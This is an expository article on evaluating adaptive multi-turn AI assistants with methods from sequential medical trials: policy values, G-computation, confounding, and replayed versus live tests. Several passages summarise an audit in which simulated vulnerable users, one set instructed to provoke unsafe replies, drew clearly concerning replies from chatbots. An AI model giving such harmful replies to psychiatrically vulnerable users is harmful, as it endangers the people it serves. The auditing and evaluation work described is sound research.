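# Evaluating adaptive multi-turn AI assistants with methods from sequential treatment trials

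## What is being compared when an assistant adapts to its user?

An AI assistant is a computer program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers people in ordinary language. Most conversations with an assistant continue past the first question. Users add details, object, change their minds or lose interest, and the assistant bases each new reply on the conversation so far. Two assistants can give equally good first answers and still differ widely in quality ten messages later, because each has led its user to write different things.

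Assistants that adapt to their users are hard to compare because marking replies one at a time reveals little about where the whole conversation goes. Medical researchers faced a problem of the same form long ago. A doctor treating a chronic illness raises a dose, switches drugs or stops treatment according to how the patient has responded so far, so researchers need to test the doctor's rule for making these choices more than any single drug. Statisticians have developed trial designs and estimators for comparing such rules. The definitions they use also fit an assistant, with replies in place of treatments.

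### Turns, histories and policies

A turn consists of one message from the user and the assistant's reply to it. The history at turn t, written H_t, is everything the assistant can see when it chooses that reply: the user's latest message, the earlier messages on both sides, the developer's instructions, and any notes the system has stored from previous sessions. The reply is written A_t. A decision point is a turn at which two or more kinds of reply are possible and an evaluator wants to compare them. Many turns are not decision points because the assistant has little to choose between.

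A policy, π, is a rule for choosing the assistant's next reply given the history. The rule may be random, written A_t ~ π(· | H_t), because language models usually draw their words from a probability distribution and so can give different replies to the same history. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, count everything that shapes the replies as part of the policy, including the standing instructions in the system prompt, the developer's fine-tuning, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is. On this definition, a developer who changes the system prompt creates a new policy, even though the underlying model is the same.

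A policy also shapes the histories it will later face, and many tests of assistants leave this out. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates static from interactive evaluation. In a static test, the designers fix the histories in advance, so the model's replies don't affect the next user message. In an interactive test, the next message depends on the reply. For example, a clarifying question may bring out a missing fact, or a tutor's hint may change what the student tries next. The survey classes most benchmarks in the family of MT-Bench, a well-known set of 80 two-turn dialogues, as static.

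The outcome, Y, is the result the evaluator cares about for one user. It might be 1 if the user's problem is solved and 0 if not. The evaluator measures a proximal outcome, such as whether the user answers, soon after a reply. A distal outcome comes at the end of the conversation or later.

With these pieces one can say what a comparison of two assistants is about. Let Y(π) be the outcome that a given user would have after talking to an assistant that follows π. Statisticians call this a potential outcome. Each user has one for every policy, and an evaluator can observe at most one of them, because nobody can have the same first conversation twice. The policy value is the average of the potential outcomes over a stated population:

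V(π) = E[Y(π)]

If the policy is random, V(π) also averages over its random draws. The better of two assistants is the one with the larger value, V(π) or V(π′). Which is larger can depend on the population and the outcome, so a comparison should specify both.

### The medical counterpart

The medical term for a policy is a dynamic treatment regime. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, illustrate it with HIV. Every patient starts antiretroviral drugs. The doctor later measures the patient's CD4 count, the number of a kind of immune cell that the virus destroys, and decides whether to continue the drugs. One regime continues them only if the count is still low, which indicates that the patient has not yet responded. Another continues them for everybody. With two yes-or-no treatment decisions and one yes-or-no measurement between them, there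 are eight possible regimes, four of which use the measurement. Richardson and Rotnitzky add that the best drug regime almost always uses measurements taken during treatment, because treatment has to stop when toxic effects appear.

The theory goes back to *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (Robins, 1986). James Robins was studying workers who were exposed to a harmful substance for years. Disabled workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so health affects later exposure as well as being affected by earlier exposure. Robins worked out how to estimate effects under such feedback and applied the method to copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic. The method showed that exposure increased deaths from all causes and from lung cancer, which the standard methods had missed.

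Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, proposed a method for estimating the best rule from data. Fast Track, a trial of a programme to prevent conduct disorders in at-risk children, motivated the work. Each semester a counsellor scored how well the family was functioning, with low scores for greater need. Families scoring 8 or less received 16 home visits the following semester, those scoring 9 to 16 received 8 visits, and those scoring higher received 4. The designers did not want to give every family the maximum because they thought too many visits might make families dependent or drive them away. They had very little information to help them set the cut-offs.

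Treatment corresponds closely enough to conversation that the notation carries over. *Adaptive Randomization Methods for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (Norwood, Davidian and Laber, 2024) defines the value of a regime d as the mean potential outcome if the whole population received treatment according to d. This is V(π) with d in place of π. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) connects the two fields directly and warns that a model that learns to imitate clinicians picks up their habits whether or not their patients did well, because imitation doesn't depend on outcomes. By the same reasoning, an assistant's reply can look just like an expert's and still come from a policy with a low value.

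Unlike a regime, which selects from a short list of treatments, a policy selects from every text the model could produce. To compare particular choices, evaluators therefore have to sort replies into kinds, such as "correct the user" or "ask a question".

### An invented example with four policies

The following example and its numbers are invented. A user tells an assistant something false about health, such as that the flu vaccine causes flu. The assistant can correct the belief at once or ask for the user's reasons. The user then either engages with the reply or pushes back. If the user engages, the conversation continues with no further decisions for the assistant. If the user pushes back, the assistant decides whether to present evidence or ask why the user objects. The outcome is 1 if the user holds an accurate belief a week later and 0 otherwise.

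| First reply | Probability that the user engages | Accurate belief if the user engaged | Accurate belief after pushback and evidence | Accurate belief after pushback and "why?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ask for reasons | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A policy here fixes the first reply and the reply to pushback, which makes four policies. The value of each is the chance of engagement times 0.7, plus the chance of pushback times the probability of success after the second reply:

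- Correct, then evidence: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45
- Correct, then ask why: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50
- Ask, then evidence: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58
- Ask, then ask why: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

The best policy opens with a question and answers pushback with evidence. An evaluator who judged the opening by its immediate effect would choose to correct the user instead, because correcting gets 50% of users to engage and asking gets only 40%. But after a correction, even the best second choice leaves only 50 in every 100 users with accurate beliefs, 8 fewer than the best policy.

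In this example, engagement is a good sign because users who engage end up with an accurate belief more often than users in any other branch. But it fails as a criterion for choosing the first reply because it leaves out what that reply makes possible afterwards. Even if every user pushed back after being asked a question, asking and then presenting evidence would still have a value of 0.50, as good as the best value possible after correcting. The result depends far more on how often evidence succeeds after a question and pushback, which is 0.5 in the table, than on how many users engage. If that success rate fell below about 0.37, correcting would be the better first reply.

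An evaluator also cannot choose the best opening without considering the second reply. Asking is the better opening if the assistant presents evidence after pushback (0.58 against 0.45 for correcting), but correcting is better if the assistant responds to pushback by asking why (0.50 against 0.46). The best second reply likewise depends on the opening.

Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make nearly this choice in *Ask or Answer*. At each turn of a conversation about health misinformation, the model decides whether to ask another question or give its final correction. They argue that rewarding only the next utterance undervalues questions, because a question helps by improving the later correction. Their reward for asking is therefore the expected quality at the end of the conversation, minus a penalty that grows with the number of questions already asked. The trained model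 had the highest penalty-adjusted score in eight of nine combinations of dataset and base model. Its lead over a baseline that asked questions on a fixed schedule was small, at 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale where most methods scored around 0.7. A language model played the users, and another rated how well the corrections suited them, so the study supports this way of posing the problem more than it supports any claim about persuading people.

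In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, 149 participants, who took part for course credit, talked with ChatGPT about flu vaccination. Their average misconception score was 2.93 before the conversation and 2.43 after. Because they all used the same assistant, this change doesn't show whether another policy would have done better.

### Which effect is in question

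"The effect of the conversation" can mean several things, and Fresh and Shin's main contribution is to separate them. In their example, a researcher randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and afterwards asks for their views of democratic institutions. A therapist assigned to the uncivil chatbot soon calms it down and has a fairly polite exchange. An internet troll assigned to the same chatbot insults it at once, and the exchange turns vicious. The conversation each person has therefore depends partly on their own behavior, even though the chatbot was assigned at random.

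The table lists the five effects that matter most for evaluating assistants, and gives their values where the invented example determines them. Here a₁ is an opening reply, c is a complete conversation, and d is the level of some feature, such as civility.

| Effect of | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | "Ask, then evidence" against "correct, then ask why": 0.08 |
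| An opening message | E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₁′)] | Asking against correcting: 0.13 if evidence follows pushback, −0.04 if "why?" does |
| A message, given its history | E[Y(H_t, a_t) − Y(H_t, a_t′)], with H_t held fixed | Evidence against "why?" after pushback: −0.10 if the assistant began by correcting, 0.20 if it began by asking |
| A whole conversation | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | Not determined |
| A conversational feature | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | Not determined |

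Fresh and Shin's full list has four more effects. The first is the effect of assignment to an experimental condition, which may combine an opening message with a policy. The second is the effect of cumulative exposure to a feature, such as the number of uncivil turns. The third is the effect of a message among histories of a similar type, and the fourth is the average of these effects over the types that occur in the data.

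The effect of a policy is the easiest to estimate. If a researcher randomly assigns users to two assistants, the difference in average outcomes estimates this effect, with no need to model what happened in the conversations. It is also the effect a developer needs to know when deciding whether to replace one system with another. However, it combines the effects of everything that differs between the assistants. A civil chatbot may also seem more expert and keep people talking longer, and the policy effect cannot show whether civility, apparent expertise or longer conversations changed the outcome.

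The effect of an opening message depends on what follows it. In the example, an experiment that randomizes the opening and uses the same assistant for the rest of every conversation would correctly find an effect of 0.13 or −0.04, depending on which assistant was used.

For a message later in the conversation, the comparison holds everything before it fixed and lets everything after it vary, including the user's reactions. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures a narrower quantity that is easily confused with this one. The researchers took finished conversations, replaced one of the assistant's replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model rewrite its later replies while the user's recorded messages stayed the same. Among 237 conversations selected for poor results, 63.7% contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the final score. This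 is good evidence that a model's earlier text can make its later replies worse. As the researchers state, the measurement excludes any effect that comes from changing what the user does next. In the vaccine example, such effects account for much of the difference between asking and correcting.

Whole conversations and their features are even harder to compare, because no experimenter can assign them. In the table of probabilities, the value is 0.7 for users who engaged after a correction and 0.2 for users who pushed back and then saw evidence. Different people may have ended up in each conversation, so the difference of 0.5 is not the effect of having one conversation instead of the other. Features also occur together. An uncivil message is often more emotional too, and even an experiment that randomized the messages would not separate the effects of incivility and emotion. Fresh and Shin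 do not advise researchers to give up on such questions, which are often the ones that theories are about, but the policy effect is the relevant one for deciding between assistants.

### Three conditions for learning a policy value from data

The four values above came from probabilities that were simply stipulated. An evaluator with real conversations has only observed frequencies. Let R be the user's reaction to the first reply. For a policy that opens with a₁ and answers reaction r with π₂(r), the calculation then becomes

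V(π) = Σ_r P(R = r | A₁ = a₁) × E[Y | A₁ = a₁, R = r, A₂ = π₂(r)]

This is a two-turn case of what Murphy calls Robins's G-computation formula. The left side concerns what would happen if everybody talked to an assistant following π. The right side contains only quantities we can estimate from records of conversations in which the assistant may have followed another policy. The two sides are equal under three conditions, which *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) gives in their current medical form.

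**Consistency** links potential outcomes to observed ones. Write Y(a₁, a₂) for the outcome that a user would have after the replies a₁ and a₂. Then

if A₁ = a₁ and A₂ = a₂, Y = Y(a₁, a₂),

and likewise R = R(a₁) for the reaction. Put in words, the user's observed outcome is the one that belongs to the replies the user actually received. This sounds like a truism, but it requires that "ask for reasons" means the same thing each time. If the category covers both a friendly question and a sarcastic one, Y(a₁, a₂) has no single meaning. For whole policies the condition is that Y = Y(π) for a user whose assistant followed π, and here updates are a threat. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* gives the example that results from a study with GPT-4 may not apply to GPT-4o, even on similar tasks. An assistant that changes halfway through a trial under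 an unchanged name is two policies. Fresh and Shin point to a related problem with systems that learn from one user and apply the lesson to the next. One person's outcome then depends on other people's conversations, whereas the notation Y(π) assumes that it does not.

**Overlap**, which medical statisticians call positivity, requires that every reply the evaluated policy might choose had a real chance of occurring in the data:

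P(A_t = a | H_t = h) > 0 for every history h that π can reach and every reply a that π might give there.

If the recorded assistant always answered pushback with evidence, the records contain no information about what happens when it asks why, however many records there are. Wang and Tom state the condition for all admissible treatments because they want to search for the best regime. Evaluating one given policy requires the condition only for the choices that policy makes. They also mention that a statistical model can fill in missing cases by extrapolation, but the answer then depends on how good the model is. The condition is very hard to meet in conversations because, as Fresh and Shin observe, a full history is so detailed that each one may be effectively unique, with no second user who reached the same point and received a different reply. Sorting messages into kinds, as the example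 does with "pushback", makes the comparison possible again but treats many different messages as the same.

**Sequential ignorability** requires that, given the recorded history, the choice of the next reply is unrelated to how the user would fare under each possible reply. With ⊥ for statistical independence,

A_t ⊥ {R(a₁), Y(a₁, a₂) for all a₁ and a₂} | H_t, at each turn t.

An experimenter can guarantee this by choosing the reply at random at each decision point, as in a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART). The probabilities may depend on the history but on nothing else. Without randomization, the condition has to be assumed. Fresh and Shin doubt that it usually holds, because a transcript may not capture user traits, such as shifting beliefs or engagement, that influence both the next message and the outcome.

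This doubt is more serious for human speakers than for software. A canvasser can react to a frown that no transcript records, but a user's hidden traits can influence a language model's reply only through the model's input. Murphy similarly notes that in computer experiments the condition holds when the program draws each decision from a distribution that depends only on past information. An evaluator therefore needs the whole input. The condition can fail if the log keeps the messages but omits a stored note saying that the user distrusts doctors, or if the analyst reduces an angry paragraph to the word "pushback" when the assistant responded to the anger. Weisenthal stresses that evaluators cannot rule out such unrecorded influences from the data alone. They also have to know how the assistant produced its replies and what the log left out.

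## Why can the effect of one reply not be read off finished conversations?

Companies that run assistants hold large numbers of finished conversations, many with some sign of how well they went. The replies that tend to precede good outcomes in these records are not necessarily ones the assistant should give more often, because a reply can precede a good outcome without causing it, and any effect it does have depends on the rest of the conversation.

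### Credit as a difference from the usual reply

A conversation contains many replies and ends in a single outcome. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards, credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to the outcome.

The usual measure of credit needs two quantities. The Q-function, Q(h, a), is the expected final outcome if the assistant gives reply a at history h and follows a stated policy from then on. V(h) is the expected outcome if the assistant follows the policy at h as well, so it is the average of Q(h, a) over the replies the policy might give there. The credit of a reply is its advantage:

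Adv(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) interprets this difference as a causal effect. A causal effect compares an action with an alternative, and when there are many alternatives it is unclear which to use. The paper compares the action with what would normally have happened, which is the policy's own mix of actions.

A reply the policy always gives therefore has an advantage of zero, however good it is. In the vaccine example, suppose the assistant opens with a question for 90% of users and always gives the better second reply. Then Q is 0.58 for asking and 0.50 for correcting, and V is 0.572. The advantage is only 0.008 for asking and −0.072 for correcting. The gap of 0.08 between them stays the same however often the assistant uses each opening, so an evaluator choosing between two replies should look at the gap.

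As the previous section showed, the gap itself changes with what the assistant does later:

| What the assistant does after pushback | Q of correcting | Q of asking | Asking minus correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks why | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| Flips a coin between evidence and "why?" | 0.475 | 0.52 | +0.045 |
| Gives the better reply for that opening | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| Always presents evidence | 0.45 | 0.58 | +0.13 |

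Pan and colleagues hoped advantages would depend less on later behavior than Q-values do. If an action has only an immediate effect, whatever follows is the same for every action and cancels out of the advantage. When they trained a program to play a simplified version of the video game Breakout, its advantages changed less than its Q-values between updates. They do not expect this stability when actions lead to completely different branches, as replies often do in a conversation.

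A single transcript reveals very little about a reply's credit. Suppose the assistant flips a coin at both decision points, and one user's conversation goes as follows:

| Event | Expected outcome afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation starts | 0.4975 | |
| The assistant asks for reasons | 0.52 | +0.0225 |
| The user pushes back | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| The assistant presents evidence | 0.50 | +0.10 |
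| The user holds an accurate belief a week later | 1 | +0.50 |

The evidence has an advantage of 0.10, but someone reading the transcript would see evidence followed by success and might give the evidence all the credit. The largest change, 0.50, is not due to either reply, because half of the users who reach that point end up with an accurate belief and this user happened to be one of them. The values in the middle column come from averages over many users, which an evaluator with real data would have to estimate.

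### Confounding by the user's mood

The simplest estimate compares users who received one reply with users who received another, but this comparison does not filter out spurious correlations. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a causal measure of credit filters them out.

In another invented example, 1,000 users have just pushed back against a correction. Half are mildly annoyed and half are angry. Whatever the assistant does next, 70% of the mildly annoyed users and 10% of the angry users will end up with an accurate belief. The assistant holds its position with 80% of the mildly annoyed users and 20% of the angry ones, and gives way with the rest.

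| Reply | Mild users | Angry users | Users with an accurate belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held its position | 400 | 100 | 280 + 10 = 290 of 500 (0.58) |
| Gave way | 100 | 400 | 70 + 40 = 110 of 500 (0.22) |

Holding firm appears to raise the success rate by 0.36, but its true effect is zero. The user's mood is a confounder because it influences both the reply and the outcome.

An evaluator who knows each user's mood can correct the comparison by weighting. Each conversation counts as 1 divided by the probability of the reply it received, given the mood. The 400 mild users with whom the assistant held its position each get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and stand for 500 people. The 100 angry users in the same row get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and also stand for 500. The weighted success rate is then

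(500 × 0.7 + 500 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.40

The same calculation for users to whom the assistant gave way also yields 0.40, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. Comparing mild users only with mild users, and angry users only with angry users, would give the same answer.

Real assistants do respond to the way users express themselves. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with psychiatric vulnerabilities in conversations with nine chatbots. They found the first clearly concerning reply in a conversation, rewrote the user message just before it in a calmer form, and had the chatbot generate new replies to both versions. The replies to the calmer version were less concerning, and the difference was very consistent (a paired t-statistic of −38). Real users who write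 more calmly probably also differ from other users in how they will fare, and a comparison of replies in finished conversations would reflect that difference.

### Do hidden traits confound an assistant's replies?

Fresh and Shin make this problem general. In their account, a person's traits, such as hostility or curiosity, influence both the conversation and the outcome. With U for the traits, R for the user's messages, H for the history and A for the reply, the arrows run

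U → R → H → A and U → Y

They then write out the bias that results when an analyst compares replies a and a′ among users with the same summary s of their history:

Bias = (E[Y(a) | A = a, s] − E[Y(a) | s]) − (E[Y(a′) | A = a′, s] − E[Y(a′) | s])

Each bracket measures how far the users who received a reply differ from everyone with that summary. If s is "pushed back" in the example above, the bias is (0.58 − 0.40) − (0.22 − 0.40) = 0.36, which is the entire apparent effect.

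The decomposition is correct, but Fresh and Shin also argue that the bias generally remains even when the analyst compares users with the same recorded history. As the previous section noted, this worry is more serious for human speakers than for software, and the argument fails for a language model whose entire input is in the log.

This is because the arrows lead from the user's traits to the reply only through the history. According to *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, an analyst can block such a route by adjusting for the measured variable in the middle, even if the trait behind it is unmeasured. In their HIV example, nobody measures the damage to a patient's immune system, which affects both the patient's CD4 count and later health. Adjusting for the count is enough because treatment depends only on the count.

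A language model's context plays the same role as the CD4 count. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats the output as a random draw that depends only on the prompt, once the model's settings are fixed. If an angry user and a mild user produce exactly the same context, the model draws its replies to both from the same distribution. Sequential ignorability therefore holds given the full context, and sampling each reply amounts to a small randomized experiment.

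The probabilities in this experiment are also available. A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole reply. To estimate the probability of a kind of reply, such as "holds its position", an evaluator can run the model again on the same context, say 200 times, and count how often it gives that kind of reply. Almost every long history is unique, but weighting needs only the probability of the reply at the history where it occurred, so it does not require a second user who reached the same point. It gives an average effect over many histories, not the effect at any one of them.

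Fresh and Shin accept the same reasoning when a researcher randomizes a reply according to the history. Their warning about hidden traits still applies to assistants in several common situations, all caused by an incomplete record or a lack of randomness.

The first is that analysts usually work with summaries of the history. Fresh and Shin state that this is safe only if the summary captures everything in the history that influences both the reply and the outcome. Small errors can leave much of the bias in place. Suppose an analyst adjusts for mood in the example above with a classifier that correctly labels 90% of the mild users and 90% of the angry users. A false effect of about 0.17 remains, nearly half of the original 0.36. Weights based on the model's probabilities given the full context would avoid this error because they don't depend on the analyst's labels. A summary that keeps the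 user's messages but drops the assistant's earlier replies can also cause bias, because those replies influenced both the user's messages and the assistant's later choices.

Memory that the log omits, such as the stored note mentioned in the previous section, has a similar effect. The user's traits also influence the reply through this memory, and adjusting for the visible messages doesn't remove that influence.

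Some products also route requests among several models. This does not bias comparisons between replies if the routing depends only on the logged text, but if it depends on the user's subscription or country, people with different chances of a good outcome get replies from different models. Logging which model answered solves this problem for comparisons between replies from the same model. Users can also influence which reply is recorded. If a product lets them ask for a new version of a reply, the version in the transcript may be the one they chose to keep.

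Deterministic decoding causes the opposite problem. An assistant that always picks the most probable next word gives one fixed reply to each context. Ignorability holds because no hidden trait can influence the reply once the context is fixed, but overlap fails because there is no second reply to the same context for comparison.

### Adjusting for a reaction that an earlier reply caused

Even a complete log does not show the analyst how to adjust for a user's reaction in the middle of a conversation. The reaction influences the assistant's second reply, so an analyst who studies that reply's effect has to adjust for it. But the first reply also influences the reaction, so adjusting for it in the ordinary way distorts the estimate of the first reply's effect. Workers' health poses the same problem in Robins's *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*.

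In the vaccine example, suppose the assistant always answers pushback by asking why. Opening with a question then lowers the success rate by 0.04. Suppose an analyst now controls for the user's reaction. Users who engaged succeed at a rate of 0.7 after either opening, and users who pushed back succeed at a rate of 0.3 after either opening, so the estimated effect is zero in both groups. The adjustment hides the harm because opening with a question lowers the success rate only by reducing how many users engage.

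The error can also make an effect look larger. If the assistant always presents evidence after pushback, asking raises the success rate by 0.13. The difference between openings is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30 among users who pushed back and zero among users who engaged. If half of all users get each opening, 55% of them push back, and the adjusted estimate is 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.165. This is too high because it leaves out the successes lost when asking makes users less likely to engage.

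A second bias arises when hidden traits also influence the reaction. Hernán and Robins demonstrate it with a hypothetical trial of 32,000 people with HIV. A coin flip decides who gets treatment at the start. A month later, patients receive treatment again with probability 0.4 if their CD4 count is high and 0.8 if it is low. Neither treatment has any effect on anyone's final health score. These are the results, with the second treatment left out because it makes no difference in any row:

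| Treated at the start? | CD4 count a month later | Patients | Average health score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | 4,000 | 84 |
| No | Low | 12,000 | 52 |
| Yes | High | 8,000 | 76 |
| Yes | Low | 8,000 | 44 |

If an analyst ignores the CD4 count and compares patients treated both times with patients never treated, treatment appears to lower the score by 13.3 points. If the analyst instead compares patients with the same count, the apparent loss is 8 points in both groups. Both estimates are wrong. The second is wrong because treatment raises CD4 counts, so among patients with the same low count, the treated ones have, on average, more severe underlying disease than the untreated ones.

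The G-computation formula from the previous section gives the right answer because it averages the scores over the counts that follow each starting treatment. The average is 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60 for patients who never get treatment and 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60 for those who always get it, so the difference is zero. Suitable weighting also works, but an ordinary regression that includes the count as a variable does not, because it too compares patients with equal counts.

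This trial randomizes both treatments and has no unmeasured confounding, so the error comes entirely from the analysis. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, likewise warn epidemiologists that they need special methods in this situation even if they have measured every confounder accurately.

The same thing can happen with conversations. People who push back against a friendly question may well be more hostile than people who push back against a blunt correction. Comparing the two openings among users with the same measured sentiment would then make the question look worse than it is. Studying only conversations that lasted at least five turns carries the same risk, because the early replies affected which users stayed.

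### Changing one reply and continuing the conversation

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by returning to a point in a conversation, changing one reply and generating what follows. Two groups published such experiments in 2026 and treated the user in opposite ways.

Weilnhammer and colleagues took their conversations from SIM-VAIL, their system for testing chatbots with simulated vulnerable users. They combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking validation for a belief, and ran each combination three times with each of nine chatbots. This produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A language model scored every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). For the experiment, the researchers took from each conversation the first reply that scored 7 or more, provided the conversation had continued after it. They left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which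 had only two such conversations. That left 518 conversations, and the reported comparison used 482 of them.

They continued each conversation twice from the same point. One branch kept the concerning reply, and the other replaced it with a safer version written by another language model. In both branches, the simulated user then wrote new messages and the chatbot answered them. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the branch with the safer version. Over five further turns, scores in that branch were an estimated 0.41 points lower on a ten-point scale, with no statistically significant sign that the gap was closing. A single reply therefore had a modest but lasting effect. The simulated user had instructions to provoke unsafe replies in both branches, and users without that aim might respond differently to the safer reply.

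Li and colleagues call the experiment described in the previous section Turn Surgery. It replaces one reply with "Acknowledged" and keeps the user's recorded messages. The conversations are tasks such as writing code, querying a database or solving a mathematics problem, with the requirements revealed bit by bit. In each of the 237 selected conversations, the model had done clearly worse than when it received all the requirements at once. Editing one reply at a time produced 1,440 usable branches. The final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.148 on average. With each conversation given equal weight, replacing a reply improved the result in 31.5% of cases, worsened it in 10.8% and made no difference in the remaining 57.7%.

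To see why the two designs estimate different effects, let a be the original reply, a′ the replacement, and R(a) the messages that the user writes after a. Then

SIM-VAIL: E[Y(a′, R(a′)) − Y(a, R(a))]

Turn Surgery: E[Y(a′, R(a)) − Y(a, R(a))]

SIM-VAIL estimates the total effect of the change, including the part caused by the user responding differently. Turn Surgery estimates only the part caused by the model reading different text of its own. In the vaccine example, suppose that conversations that opened with a correction open with a question instead, and that the assistant asks why after any pushback. The success rate falls by 0.04 if the users react to the question, but doesn't change if their reactions stay as recorded.

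A developer who wants to change how an assistant replies needs the total effect. The narrower effect helps in deciding whether to delete the assistant's old replies from the context before it writes its next one, because the user's messages are already fixed at that point. Li and colleagues also tested this by replacing all the earlier replies in 2,973 conversations not selected for poor results. The average score rose by only 0.027. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 50.9% of failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of successful ones into failures. It clearly helped on tasks that required calls to other software (+0.223) but did harm on coding tasks (−0.133).

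The much larger figure of 0.148 may be partly luck, because of how Li and colleagues chose the conversations and what they compared them with. On the pass-or-fail tasks, every selected conversation had failed, so a new attempt could only match or improve on the old result. They tried about six edits per conversation and compared each edited branch with the original score, not with a fresh, unedited run. Results varied between runs even though they used the models' least random setting. When they repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. SIM-VAIL's comparison is better because both of its branches are new.

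The estimated effect of a reply also depends on what replaces it. SIM-VAIL compares a concerning reply with a safer one that the tested chatbot might never have written, and Turn Surgery compares a reply with an almost empty one. The advantage is measured against what the same assistant would usually say at that point. To estimate it, a researcher would sample replacements from the assistant, given the same history, and let the user respond to each. Researchers can repeat this as often as necessary with a simulated user, but a real person can't return to an earlier point, so an experiment with people has to randomize the reply among different users who reach similar points.

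## Do replayed conversations rank assistants as live ones do?

Many tests of assistants use recorded conversations, which give every candidate the same input. The comparison can still be unfair, because the recordings come from a script or from conversations with another assistant, and a candidate's own conversations might never have reached the same point.

### Three test formats

In a last-reply test, the assistant receives a complete recorded history and writes only the next reply, which a judge scores. In a user-message replay, the assistant writes all the replies, but the user's messages come from a record and stay the same whatever the assistant writes. In a live test, the assistant converses with a person or a user simulator (a language model that plays the user). As *SimulatorArena* (2025) recounts, researchers used to score single replies to human-written histories. MT-Bench and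 its variants then adopted pre-written user messages, which tend to make conversations shallow and unnatural.

Let π be the policy under test and μ the logging policy, meaning the policy that produced the recorded conversations. Write s(H_T, A_T) for the score of the last reply, A_T, after the history H_T. All three formats estimate an average of this score, but over different conversations:

- Last-reply test: H_T comes from μ, and only A_T comes from π.
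- User-message replay: the user's messages come from conversations with μ, and every reply comes from π.
- Live test: the whole conversation comes from π and a user who reacts to it.

If the score is the outcome of interest, the live test estimates V(π) for the kind of user in the test. The last-reply test estimates the value of a policy that follows μ until the last turn and then switches to π. User-message replay generally doesn't estimate the value of any policy, because the recorded user may answer a question that the tested assistant never asked.

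The vaccine example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the judge's scores match the success rates given earlier, and the recordings come from an assistant that always opens with a correction or from one that always opens with a question. The tests would then give these results:

| Policy | Live | Last reply, correcting source | Last reply, asking source | User messages, correcting source | User messages, asking source |
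|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, then evidence | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Correct, then ask why | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ask, then evidence | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Ask, then ask why | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A last-reply test can't detect differences between opening replies, so policies with the same second reply always tie. When the replayed histories come from the correcting assistant, the test gives higher scores to policies that ask why, and the policy that performs best in live conversations ties for last. Policies that present evidence score higher when the histories come from the asking assistant.

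User-message replay finds the best policy with either source. But like Li and colleagues' Turn Surgery experiment, it misses the 0.04 difference between the two policies that ask why, because the recorded users can't react to the opening.

Neither kind of replay can measure a distal outcome, such as what a user believes a week later, because no user had the tested conversation. Evaluators have to score the text instead.

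### Similar pass rates can hide different verdicts

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats on a benchmark of 490 scenarios. In each, a simulated user reveals requirements gradually, then makes a final request that the assistant can answer well only by considering all of them together. In one scenario, the user owns a small bakery with two part-time employees and about $8,000 in monthly revenue. The owner describes a modest partnership with a coffee shop, then adds daily 6 a.m. deliveries, a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes, and finally asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the assistant must point out that the plan has become too big for the business.

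TurnFlow's simulator first uses a language model to interpret the assistant's latest reply. Fixed rules then decide what the user does next, and a language model puts it into words. Chen and colleagues compared this live format with three alternatives on the same 200 cases:

| Format | Cases passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply only | 65 | 32.5% |
| Replayed user messages | 70 | 35.0% |
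| Live simulated user | 73 | 36.5% |
| Fixed disclosure | 87 | 43.5% |

In fixed disclosure, templates present the scenario's information in a set order, with no language model playing the user. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher pass rate under fixed disclosure to clearer presentation, since a simulated user sometimes omits or rephrases facts.

Of the 200 cases, 70 passed under user-message replay and 73 passed the live test, but these totals don't show whether the same cases passed both. If all 70 also passed live, the two formats gave the same result on 197 cases. If no case passed both, they gave the same result on only 57. A single pass rate per format also can't show how models rank. If replay lowered a strong model's rate by ten points and raised a weak model's by ten, their average would stay the same, but the gap between them would shrink by twenty points.

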